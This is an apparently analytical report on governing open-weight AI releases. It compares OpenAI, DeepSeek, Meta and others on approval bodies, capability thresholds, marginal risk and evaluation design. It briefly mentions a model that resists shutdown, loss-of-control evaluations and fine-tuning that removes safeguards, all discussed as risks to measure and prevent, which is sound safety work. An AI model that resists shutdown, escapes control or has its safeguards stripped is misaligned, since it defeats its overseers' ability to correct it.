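The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, separates expert advice from the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

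According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then assesses the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, but has no vote on the release.

OpenAI intended the group to be advisory from the beginning. In the beta version of the framework, it created the group to help the leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. The group was also to maintain a fast-track process for emergencies. Advice can still be powerful, because an executive who rejects a written warning from senior colleagues takes a personal risk if the warning proves correct, particularly if the board sees it.

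Unlike the advisory group, the board committee can delay a launch over safety concerns. Peters reported for The Verge in September 2024 that OpenAI was turning it into an independent oversight committee with this authority. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and its members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency. Company leaders were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases.

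The committee therefore relies on the people whose decisions it reviews for much of its information. If a briefing leaves out a disputed test, committee members may never learn that they had a reason to intervene. They also need the briefing early, especially before an open release.

On paper, DeepSeek's committee has more power over an open release than OpenAI's advisory group, because DeepSeek needs the committee's approval while OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's advice. But OpenAI has a stronger check on its executives, because a board committee can delay a launch.

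| Job | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing the standard | AI Technology Ethics Committee | Safety Advisory Group |
| Testing the model | Evaluators who are independent of release managers, according to ChinaTechNews | Staff who report to the Safety Advisory Group on capabilities and safeguards |
| Approving a release | For open weights, the committee at L2 and L3, and standard procedures at L1 | Leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
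| Checking from outside the executive team | Outside experts, when the company invites them | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch |

The table omits monitoring after release because it is harder to assign to a single body. The evaluators know which dangers they looked for, the security staff follow attacks, and the people who deal with outside developers hear about modified versions first. Each group may reasonably assume that another is monitoring the model. A developer can avoid this by naming one person for each published model who collects reports from all three groups and can bring serious ones to the approving body.

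### A founder's decision at Meta

Formal procedures matter less if one person controls the company. Fortune (2024) describes how Meta came to release Llama 2, an influential early open-weight model, in July 2023. People at Meta were deadlocked over whether to release it openly. Two earlier open releases had gone badly and drawn criticism from scientists and US senators. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke to supporters, opponents and people in between. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, recalled that Zuckerberg made the final decision himself.

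Zuckerberg consulted widely, and a deadlocked company needed somebody to decide. But he was Meta's founder and controlling shareholder, so directors who disagreed would have had little leverage over him. Llama 2 was much weaker than the open models of 2026, so there is little reason to call the decision reckless, but it shows how much can depend on one executive's views.

Meta has since written a policy for severe risks, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Now in its second version, it covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. A written policy helps staff who raise concerns, because they can point to a commitment the company has made instead of relying on their own judgement, but it has limited effect if the chief executive has already made up his mind.

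In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. In an essay accompanying the announcement, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and presented open models as a way to compete with Chinese developers. Meta may well have finished its safety assessment before it announced the plan. If a company announces a release before finishing its assessment, a veto becomes harder, because an evaluator who finds a serious problem must ask the chief executive to break a public promise. A developer can avoid this by announcing an open release only after the approving body has agreed to it.

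### When one person has several jobs

A small research group may have fewer than seven people working on safety, too few to form a committee from seven teams. One lead might write the policy, choose the benchmarks and recommend publication, then answer questions about the model for the next year. A lead who does all of this understands the reasons for each test and does not lose information in handovers between departments. Colleagues who talk every day may also notice a worrying result faster than a large company with a formal reporting system.

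A single blind spot can affect every stage. If the lead knows a lot about toxic language but little about hacking, the policy may not mention hacking, so nobody tests for it, raises it at approval or looks for hacking incidents afterwards. This can happen even when everyone involved is careful and honest.

Ai2 has spread safety work more widely, first through the group that graded its artifacts in 2023 and later through its Safety Committee and Safety Review Board. These groups include people who would notice different problems. However, a board that reviews research may only be able to give advice, not stop a release.

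A group that can separate only two jobs should probably separate testing from approval. The lead can still write the standard and run the tests, but someone who did not work on the model should read the results and be able to block the release. At a university this could be a senior researcher from another department. Another option is to outsource the ethics review committee, which the Chinese draft regulation would allow for universities as well as companies. Several small developers could then share one committee with more expertise than any of them could afford alone.

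A developer can also have outsiders test its model. A small institute could hire an evaluator on the terms DeepSeek used with Concordia AI, which gave DeepSeek no control over the findings. If it could not pay, it could exchange evaluations with another institute. It would still have to decide what to do with the results. Even if an outside evaluator reports that a model resists being shut down, the developer remains responsible for the decision to publish it, unless the contract gives the evaluator a veto.

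These arrangements should depend on what a group releases. An institute whose models are far behind the best open-weight models in every dangerous domain can reasonably use a lighter process than DeepSeek's. But it should still review its datasets and code separately, since their risks do not depend on how capable its model is.

### How these arrangements fail

The most obvious failure occurs when the people who train a model also evaluate it. After months of work they may want to publish it, and their bonuses or promotions may depend on a launch. They also make many small choices that affect the result, such as which prompts to use, how many attempts to allow and when to stop testing. A team can make a model seem less dangerous without falsifying anything, by ending a capability test as soon as it gets a reassuring result.

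Evaluators who are completely separate from the training team may underestimate what a model can do, because the training team usually knows best how to get good performance from it. For this reason, METR's template calls for state-of-the-art methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Evaluators therefore need the trainers' help, but they should choose the tests themselves, and the trainers should not be able to edit the report or control the evaluators' careers.

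A committee made up entirely of insiders can fail even when its members are competent and sincere, because they share the company's assumptions, hear the same arguments for publishing and know how a delay would hurt their colleagues. DeepSeek can invite outside experts "when necessary", but the company decides when that is. It is most likely to overlook the need when everyone on the committee already agrees. A permanent outside member could object in those cases.

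Besides the board committee, OpenAI planned to bring in outsiders through a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners, as Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg. The council would work closely with OpenAI's teams and could tell them how attackers would use a new model, but as an advisory group it could not stop the release. Outsiders also know less about a model than its developers, may have only a few hours to read a long report, and can become reluctant to criticise a company that pays them or gives them valuable access.

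Leaders may also overrule the experts, which OpenAI's framework explicitly allows. An override is not always a mistake, since an advisory group can be too cautious or misunderstand a test. But an unrecorded override is more dangerous, because nobody can later check whether the leaders had a good reason. A company could require the executive to write down the reason for rejecting the advice and send it to the board before the company releases the weights. This would take an honest executive perhaps an hour, and it would make a bad reason much harder to hide.

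A company can also close the team that raises concerns. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Approval under the Preparedness Framework passes through the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board committee, so the closure did not remove a formal step and is weak evidence that OpenAI's release decisions became less safe. The effect may be less direct, because staff with time to think about long-term problems can raise them months before formal review, when plans are easier to change. An approval committee that meets shortly before launch cannot easily replace this early warning.

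An open-weight model may stay in use for years after the people who tested it have left the company. If a researcher then finds a flaw, someone at the company has to know which tests the evaluators ran, which results they doubted and who should warn users. A policy can assign this duty to a permanent position and require the company to name a successor when its holder leaves. Under METR's template, companies would review their policies at least once a year and whenever a material change could undermine them. Losing the main evaluation team should count as such a change.

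### Why executives might still have the last word

OpenAI leaves the final decision to its leadership, with good reason. Open weights benefit hospitals, researchers and defenders, and an executive has to consider these benefits as well as safety. A committee responsible only for preventing harm has little reason to give them much weight, because its members will be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful model.

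It is also easier to hold one person accountable than a committee. If seven people approve a release by majority vote, each can later blame the others, but a chief executive who signs the decision cannot. In an emergency, one person can act within minutes. A committee's veto may be weaker than it looks, because in most companies the executives choose its members and can rewrite its rules. Openly giving executives the last word at least makes it clear who holds the power.

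Executives sometimes use that power to delay training for safety reasons. According to 刘, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused internal model training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its protections. Only people with authority over the whole company could easily impose such delays. 刘 also cautions that it is unclear whether AI companies will keep their safety commitments when they conflict with commercial interests, a conflict that executives face most directly.

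These arguments show that executives should be able to stop a release. They are less convincing as reasons to let executives publish weights over the objections of the people who assessed the risk. A committee that wrongly blocks an open release delays it, but nobody can undo a release that an executive wrongly approved over the committee's objections. For models that might cause severe harm, it therefore makes sense to require both the committee and the executive to agree, which lets either stop publication. The executive is still responsible for the decision and can still weigh the benefits.

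Such a rule would slow some releases that turn out to be harmless, and a cautious committee could block a valuable model for a long time. A developer could limit these delays by requiring the committee to give written reasons and to reconsider when new evidence arrives. It could also apply the rule only to models above a stated level of risk, as DeepSeek does by sending only L2 and L3 weights to its committee.

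## How release thresholds are set

DeepSeek's committee considers only models above a certain threshold, so where the threshold is set matters as much as the committee does. Developers set such thresholds in three main ways. They can fix a capability level in advance, such as the ability to help a beginner make a known biological weapon. They can compare the candidate with existing models, called reference models, and see whether it goes beyond them. Or they can judge the overall risk, which depends on what the model can do, who might misuse it and how well society would cope.

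These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a new model gives beginners real help with a known pathogen, but five models that anyone can download already do the same. The new model crosses the fixed level, yet it adds little to what the other five provide. An overall judgement could favour or oppose release, depending for instance on whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences.

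Developers of open-weight models have had few examples to follow when setting release thresholds. Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open weights. The older policies, mostly from companies that host their best models, rely on fixed levels.

### Fixed capability levels at OpenAI and Meta

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds capability thresholds among their shared features. It defines these as the points at which specific abilities would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

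The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High could make an existing route to severe harm easier, while a model at Critical could open a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic technical training who want to create a known threat. Before OpenAI deploys a model at High, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at Critical also requires safeguards during development.

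Meta defined its risk levels in its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, which preceded its current policy. The company started from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill, and then identified the scenarios that could produce them. If a model significantly helped bring about one of these scenarios but did not make it possible, Meta classified the model as high risk and would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce that risk, the company would stop development.

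The word "uniquely" means that the grade of Meta's model could depend on what rivals had already published. If criminals could carry out the same attack with another company's model, Meta's model would not be unique. OpenAI's level for biology also involves a comparison, because "meaningful" help means help beyond what a person could get elsewhere. But OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so the models other companies publish later don't change the baseline.

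Fixed levels let evaluators design their tests in advance, and a developer can see months ahead that a model is approaching a level. In practice, they are stricter for open weights than for hosted models. OpenAI could release a hosted model at High if monitoring, account bans and filters reduced the risk enough. A developer cannot enforce those measures on open weights, so under OpenAI's rule it could publish a model at High only if the model's built-in safeguards survived hostile fine-tuning, which current ones generally do not.

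The fixed levels are still inexact, because competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model's help is meaningful. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies still lacked measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for safeguards.

A fixed threshold can also stop being useful. If ten downloadable models already exceed it, withholding the eleventh protects almost nobody. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it has said that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. This exception is sensible, but it means that a careless competitor can cause OpenAI's rule to be loosened, as well as Meta's.

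### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy centres on comparison with other models. According to 赵, it uses two references: the strongest model that anyone can currently download, and the frontier reference, which consists of the world's leading models that are available only through controlled interfaces.

Evaluators compare the candidate with both references in each of the policy's four domains. The candidate therefore gets a separate tier, with its own requirements, for each domain.

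| Tier in a domain | How the candidate compares | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier reference | A red-line analysis, strict use of safeguards, tests without service guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and the committee's approval |
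| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier reference | A red-line analysis showing a recorded safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that the company treats as unacceptable. In a red-line analysis, evaluators estimate the residual risk and check how close it comes to that line. At L2, 程 reports, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that keep working after publication, which favours filtering the training data over running filters on the company's own servers. At L3, the default changes to withholding the weights, and DeepSeek may publish them only if the analysis shows a safety margin between the residual risk and the red line.

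The following scores are invented and run from 0 to 100. A higher score means greater dangerous capability, except in the last row, where it means a greater tendency and ability to escape control.

| Domain | Candidate | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier reference | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 83 | 70 | 81 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 52 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 64 | 78 | L2 |
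| Loss of control | 43 | 55 | 69 | L1 |
| Average | 61 | 62 | 76 | (not used) |

DeepSeek grades each domain separately, so the candidate is L3 for cyberattacks even though on average it is slightly weaker than the open-weight reference. If DeepSeek graded models on their averages, the candidate would be L1, and the company could publish a model better at cyberattacks than any leading closed model after a routine assessment. DeepSeek cannot publish the weights for only three of the four domains, so the whole model has to meet the L3 requirement. It also needs a red-line analysis for manipulation, where it is L2.

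The candidate leads the frontier by only two points in hacking. A second round of tests might put it at 80, which would make it L2. The level also depends heavily on how evaluators test the reference models. Closed models sometimes refuse to attempt hacking tasks, which lowers their scores and makes a candidate look closer to the frontier than it is. This error is on the side of caution. The error is in the other direction if evaluators work harder to get the best results from the open-weight reference than from their own candidate, which could then drop to L1.

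The frontier reference is a group of models, and it is unclear from press accounts whether a candidate must match the best of them or only one of them to reach L3. If three closed models score 74, 78 and 81 at hacking, a candidate that scores 76 is L2 if it must match the best, but L3 if matching any one is enough. The latter rule is more cautious. DeepSeek could clarify this in a sentence, and should do so before a candidate's release depends on it.

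### Marginal risk, and how small steps add up

The case for comparing models rests on marginal risk, which is the risk with the release minus the risk without it:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the model − risk if it does not

If experts expect 100 serious cyberattacks on hospitals next year without a new model and 105 with it, the model's marginal risk is five attacks a year. The estimate of 100 has to account for everything attackers could use instead, such as search engines, existing hacking tools, hosted models and weights that are already public. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They also point out that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with these alternatives.

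"Cheap and accessible" is an important condition because DeepSeek's tiers measure capability but not price. A model slightly weaker than the best open-weight model counts as L1, but many more people can use it if it fits on an ordinary laptop or costs much less to run. In AISI's simulated attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a fortieth as much to run as GLM-5.2. The marginal risk of an L1 release can therefore be larger than its tier implies.

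A more serious difficulty appears when developers judge a long series of releases one at a time. Suppose every developer accepts a release that raises the expected number of attacks by no more than 5%. The first release takes the number from 100 to 105. The next developer treats 105 as the situation without its own model, and its release takes the number to just over 110. These figures are also invented:

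| Releases so far | Expected attacks a year | Rise from the latest release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 208 | 5% | 108% |

After fifteen releases, the number of attacks has more than doubled, although every developer has kept to the limit. If several companies made these releases, each could truthfully say that its contribution was small and that someone else would have published a similar model anyway. This argument is reasonable for any one release, but when every developer relies on it, nothing limits the total increase in attacks.

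Real risk would not rise this smoothly. Defenders use open models too, so some releases could reduce the number of successful attacks, and many new models are no better at hacking than existing ones. The table shows only that limiting each step does not limit their total.

DeepSeek's tiers give some protection here. An L1 model is weaker than the open-weight reference, so publishing it cannot raise the reference. Only an L2 or L3 release can, and both require a red-line analysis. But the tiers apply only to DeepSeek's own models, so Moonshot, Z.ai or Meta can raise the reference without following DeepSeek's rule, which makes the comparison easier for DeepSeek's next candidate.

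### How a tier can fall while the model stays the same

For example, suppose that in December DeepSeek finishes the candidate with 83 points for hacking, decides not to publish it yet, and grades it twice more in the following six months. These scores are also invented.

| Month | Candidate | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier reference | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 83 | 70 | 81 | L3 |
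| March | 83 | 70 | 88 | L2 |
| June | 83 | 85 | 88 | L1 |

If a new closed model advanced the frontier in March and a rival published stronger weights in June, DeepSeek's candidate model would go from a presumption against publication to a routine assessment, even though DeepSeek had not changed it. This could happen quickly, because leading open-weight models have recently been only a few months behind closed ones.

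Marginal risk can justify the fall in June, because anyone who wants a model for hacking can now download a better one. It supports the fall in March much less. The new closed model runs behind filters and monitoring, and criminals cannot remove its refusals on their own computers, so publishing the candidate would still give them something new. A better reason for the easier treatment is that defenders have had a stronger model to work with and may have used it to find and repair the weaknesses that the candidate could exploit. How much this helps depends on whether hospitals and water companies have installed the repairs, which a comparison of scores cannot show.

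A moving reference also affects how companies behave. A developer with an L3 model can improve its safeguards or wait for others to catch up, and waiting takes less effort. The least cautious developer strongly influences the others, because its release lowers the tier of every similar model still awaiting a decision.

The L2 tier depends on a gap between open and closed models. In December it covers scores from 70 up to 81. By June it covers only 85 to 88, a range that could easily be smaller than the error in the tests. If an open-weight model reached 88, L2 would disappear. A candidate scoring 87 would then get the lightest treatment, L1, and one scoring 88 would get the strictest, L3.

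DeepSeek's definitions of L1 and L3 would conflict if open models overtook closed ones. For example, if the open-weight reference were 90 and the frontier reference 88, a candidate scoring 89 would be L1 because it is below the strongest open-weight model, but also L3 because it is above the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro has already beaten two leading closed models on a software engineering test, though the test did not measure dangerous abilities. DeepSeek could avoid the conflict by counting open-weight models as part of the frontier reference, or by always applying the stricter tier.

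### Red lines, safety margins and the cumulative record

Red lines are DeepSeek's main protection against a reference point that moves, because they do not change when a competitor releases something. The news site Guancha (2026) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* that there are five red lines for the four domains. DeepSeek borrows them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That framework treats biological and chemical risks separately, which probably explains the fifth red line. Each red line describes a combination of where people use the model, who or what could cause the harm, and which abilities make the harm possible.

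Guancha also noticed that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, a day after publication. The removal is only weak evidence that the company has changed its mind, because companies take documents down for other reasons, such as to correct them, and ChinaTechNews was still describing the rule as DeepSeek's policy on 5 December. The details of the tiers could still change.

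The safety margin that DeepSeek requires at L3 is a simple subtraction:

safety margin = red line − estimated residual risk

If the red line is at 80 on a risk scale and evaluators estimate a model's residual risk at 60, the margin is 20. But if the estimate could be off by 25, the true risk might be 85, which is over the line. A margin is reassuring only if it is larger than the likely error. That error is especially large for open-weight models, because their residual risk depends on whether safety training survives the changes people make after release, so an open-weight developer needs a bigger margin than a hosting company with the same estimate. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to show the wider uncertainty for open weights in their estimates and account for it when using them.

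DeepSeek has not announced how large the margin must be. It will record the margin internally, but ChinaTechNews reports that the company has not committed to publishing the full analysis, so outsiders may be unable to tell a margin of 20 from a margin of 2. 程 describes measuring safety margins as a problem that the whole industry still has to solve.

Red lines have no role at L1, which leaves a gap. The strongest open-weight model might already have crossed the red line for cyberattacks because its developer had no such line. A slightly weaker DeepSeek model would then be L1 even if it had crossed the line too. Under DeepSeek's policy, the company will not go ahead with a release whose residual risk it considers unacceptable, so the ordinary assessment might still catch the problem. Relying on that assessment seems unwise when DeepSeek could, with little extra work, carry out a red-line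 analysis in any domain where the strongest open-weight model is close to a red line.

The policy also covers risk that accumulates across releases. According to 程, when DeepSeek estimates a risk, it records the severity and likelihood of the harm, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the release adds to the risk, both on its own and cumulatively. With the cumulative figure, somebody at the company should see the 63% rise after ten releases as well as the 5% rise from the latest one.

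This improves on looking only at marginal risk, but DeepSeek only has to record the cumulative figure. As far as press accounts show, it does not have to keep the figure below any particular value. The figure also depends on where the company starts counting. If it resets its starting point every year, the record will omit most of the accumulated rise. A fixed starting date, such as OpenAI's 2021, would prevent this. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. A company can count only the contributions it knows about, so a limit on the total would work best if several developers agreed on it. The preliminary report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which Tse and colleagues cite, calls for shared and standardised thresholds.

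### Zones and an overall judgement of risk

Concordia AI and Z.AI place less weight on how a model ranks. In their framework, a developer judges the risk that would remain after release and puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement of the risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people remove the model's safeguards or retrain it for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation and basic safety measures |
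| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and by the sites that host the files | Restricts the release or widens access in steps |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

The zones do not correspond to DeepSeek's tiers, which depend on how a model compares with others. A weak model could be L3 if every other model were weaker still, yet it would belong in the green zone. The red zone would include a very dangerous model even if it were L1 because something worse was already public. A model in the green zone must also remain acceptable even after someone has deliberately made it worse.

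A developer considers four factors when placing a model. The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including the equipment it depends on, the law and any human oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off a harm, such as a criminal, a careless engineer or a fault in the model. The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

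Tse and colleagues call for particular attention to bottlenecks within the enabling capability, meaning the abilities that determine whether an attack succeeds. Someone who wants to make a weapon may find plenty of general biology in textbooks but get stuck when an experiment fails. A model with ordinary knowledge of biology but unusual skill at correcting failed experiments could therefore be more dangerous than one that scores higher overall.

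They divide potential sources of threat into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. Running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power, so at first the danger from those models comes mainly from the better-equipped groups. This is an argument for releasing very large models, but it weakens as soon as one of those groups publishes a modified version or someone rents out access to it.

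For Tse and colleagues, a model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb. The environment, the threat source and the capability together determine the risk, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. They provide no units, weights or equation, but recommend judging all four factors together and reject separate tests for each one. The EU's code of practice also depends on judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) records that the code's signatories agree to decide whether to develop or release a model according to whether they consider its systemic risks acceptable.

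An overall judgement can take account of facts that a score leaves out. For example, two identical models could deserve different treatment if most DNA suppliers began screening orders between the two releases. But an overall judgement is also easier to manipulate than a score. An executive who wants to release a model can give slightly more weight to resilience, and no outsider can prove that the weighting is wrong. Requiring evaluators to write down their view of each factor before they discuss the release would make this harder.

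Tse and colleagues relate the threshold to the resilience of the society that receives the model. This raises another difficulty for open weights in particular, because people download them everywhere. A release that a country with well-defended hospitals could withstand will also reach criminals who attack hospitals that have old software and no security staff. A cautious developer would base its judgement on the places least able to cope, but applying that standard strictly might prevent nearly every release of a capable model.

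### Why the line is lower for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that a capability acceptable in a hosted model can be too dangerous in an open-weight one. A hosting company's guardrails reduce the risk and keep some users out, whereas an open release reaches all four groups of users. Hostile fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that the model does not show when released.

A hypothetical example shows how these reasons combine. Suppose a company sets a limit of 80 on a hacking test for a hosted model. For an open-weight model, it subtracts 10 points because a skilled team could raise the score by that much through fine-tuning, and another 5 because it will be unable to monitor or exclude users. The limit for the open-weight model, tested as released, is then 65.

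A developer has to avoid applying the same correction twice. If the developer fine-tunes the model for hacking before testing it, the score already includes the extra 10 points, so the developer should compare it with 75. Comparing it with 65 would block models that are within the company's own limit. Tse and colleagues recommend both a lower threshold for the model as released and an assessment of what attackers could extract from it, so a company that adopts their framework needs to be clear about which limit applies to each score.

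Hosted and open models also differ less in practice than in principle, since fine-tuning services can weaken a hosted model's safeguards too. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the higher limit for hosted models assumes the company manages them well. A hosting company with poor monitoring should use a limit closer to the open-weight one.

A lower limit will keep private some models that would have helped hospitals and security researchers. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek's policy takes into account the benefits to defenders, who can run open models on their own systems and build safety tools with them. Tse and colleagues also say that open weights can strengthen society's resilience, and they think that limits could rise over time as communities find threats and defend against them. That depends on defences improving faster than open models become more capable and reach attackers. Defenders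 are not always fast enough. GLM-5.3, for example, turned Firefox repairs into attacks before users had received the repairs.

### Evaluation in proportion to risk

Many developers lack the people and money to assess every model fully against every threshold. In June 2026, Paskov and colleagues proposed evaluating models in proportion to their risk, so that those most likely to cause serious harm receive the most scrutiny. This could mean a few days of work for a university group with a small translation model, and months for a company whose model might be the best in the world at hacking.

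Tse and colleagues apply the same principle to open weights. They want the most intensive evaluation, with an outside audit, for models more capable than the best closed models. Models as capable as the best closed ones would need standard tests and shared safety guidance, and much less capable models would need only a simplified evaluation. DeepSeek's tiers are similar.

The principle is sound but partly circular, because a developer has to know something about a model's risk before deciding how carefully to measure it. A quick first test can solve this problem if the developer sets a low enough cutoff for further testing. With a threshold of 80, for example, it might fully evaluate every model that scores above 60 on the quick test. The developer would evaluate some harmless models unnecessarily, but that is a minor drawback compared with publishing a dangerous model that happened to score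 low on the quick test.

An early test result can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change in the training data, later training, architecture, tools the model can use or method of release. A change in the method of release matters most for a company that hosts a model first and opens it later. The model may be unchanged after six months as a hosted service, but publishing the weights removes the protections around it, so the developer needs to assess it again first.

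## What tests show whether a model meets the criteria

Developers cannot safely test directly whether a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Evaluators therefore choose a harmless task as a substitute, decide what score would be too high and assume a particular kind of attacker. Each choice affects how reliable a passing score is as evidence of safety.

### From a criterion to a test

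Suppose a developer will not publish a model that gives meaningful help to someone with basic biology training who wants to make a known pathogen. To apply this criterion, evaluators need a task that measures such help. Failed experiments often hold beginners back, so it is sensible to test how well the model can diagnose them.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a test of this kind that they built at OpenAI. Biologists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and were not available online. They then introduced an error into a step and described how the experiment would turn out. The model had to work out what had gone wrong. The test covers 52 procedures.

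The developer also needs a pass level. Twelve experts answered one question about each procedure, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of the experts' scores as a warning level. This level is easy to explain, but a model might help a beginner long before it matches a strong expert, so a cautious developer would choose a lower one.

The developer should set the limit before anyone sees the model's score, because a team that knows its model scored 58 can easily find reasons for a limit of 60. The tests should also be chosen before the results are known. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, committed to a set of benchmarks before it evaluated DeepSeek V4, so it could not drop the ones with inconvenient results.

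A short test also makes for an imprecise limit. If a model answers half of 52 questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.14, or 14 percentage points

On another set of similar questions, the model could plausibly have scored anything from 36% to 64%. A developer that considers 60% dangerous should not treat 50% as a clear pass. It can write more questions, or lower the limit to about 46%.

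Sets of questions are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but real misuse usually involves a long exchange in which the person tries something, fails and asks again. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes two methods that come closer to real misuse. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the part of attackers. In an uplift trial, evaluators give the model to one group of people and compare their results with those of a group without it. In a March 2026 trial, beginners with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as beginners with only internet search.

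An uplift trial is the most direct measure of "meaningful help", but it is slow, and the result depends heavily on who takes part and how much time they get. A developer could test every candidate model with question sets and run trials only on those that score close to the limit.

### The attacker behind the test

In a paper that began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang argues that nobody can interpret a misuse test without knowing which attacker the evaluators had in mind. Zhang looked for descriptions of attackers in the safety policies twelve developers had published by April 2026. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Cohere and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Most of the detailed descriptions came from companies that keep their best models closed, while DeepSeek and other major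 open-weight developers had published very little on the subject.

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers, and applies the scheme to two invented attackers. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone and has access to a shared university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals who want money quickly.

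| Attribute | Lowest to highest tier | Lone researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts, up to makes breakthroughs | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Knowledge of the field | None, up to mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | One person or a few, up to an institution | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Equipment and facilities | Public resources, up to large facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
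| Money | Under $1,000, up to over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time | Under a day, up to over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The researcher already knows the biology, so a model's high score on a quiz about pathogens is weak evidence that it would help him. Evaluators should test whether the model can plan a project and solve practical problems, and they should recruit experts for any trial. The criminals know less about their target, so a test of factual knowledge is much more relevant to them, as is a test of whether the model speeds up research on a particular company's systems.

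The tiers are harder to apply than they look in the table. Zhang says the researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer services. That fits the lowest technical tier, but Zhang puts him in the second, whose members can run models themselves. This matters for open weights because someone in the lowest tier would need help to run a downloaded model.

An attacker's time and money also determine how many attempts a test should allow. If a model has a chance *p* of completing an attack on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is:

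1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, the chance that it works at least once is about 5% in five attempts and about 63% in a hundred. Evaluators who stop after five attempts are in effect assuming an attacker with little time or money. Zhang cites research by AISI in which models completed more hacking tasks when they had larger computing budgets. Earlier tests with small budgets therefore probably underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do.

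### Why a downloaded model needs harsher tests

Downloaded weights do not include the guardrails of a hosted service, so an open-weight developer has to test the model without them. The developer also needs worst-case tests, which measure what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards or retrained it for harm.

According to Tse and colleagues, ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while simulated tampering gives a better estimate of the upper bound. They consider worst-case tests necessary before an open release. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. Refusal tests are therefore least informative for the largest models, which are usually the ones developers most need to assess.

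One skilled team can modify a model for everyone else to use, so a worst-case test should assume that the people modifying it have a lot of money and expertise. The test should then measure how much the modified model helps someone with very little of either. If evaluators assumed that a beginner both modifies and uses the model, they would miss the danger from copies that other people have already altered.

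### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

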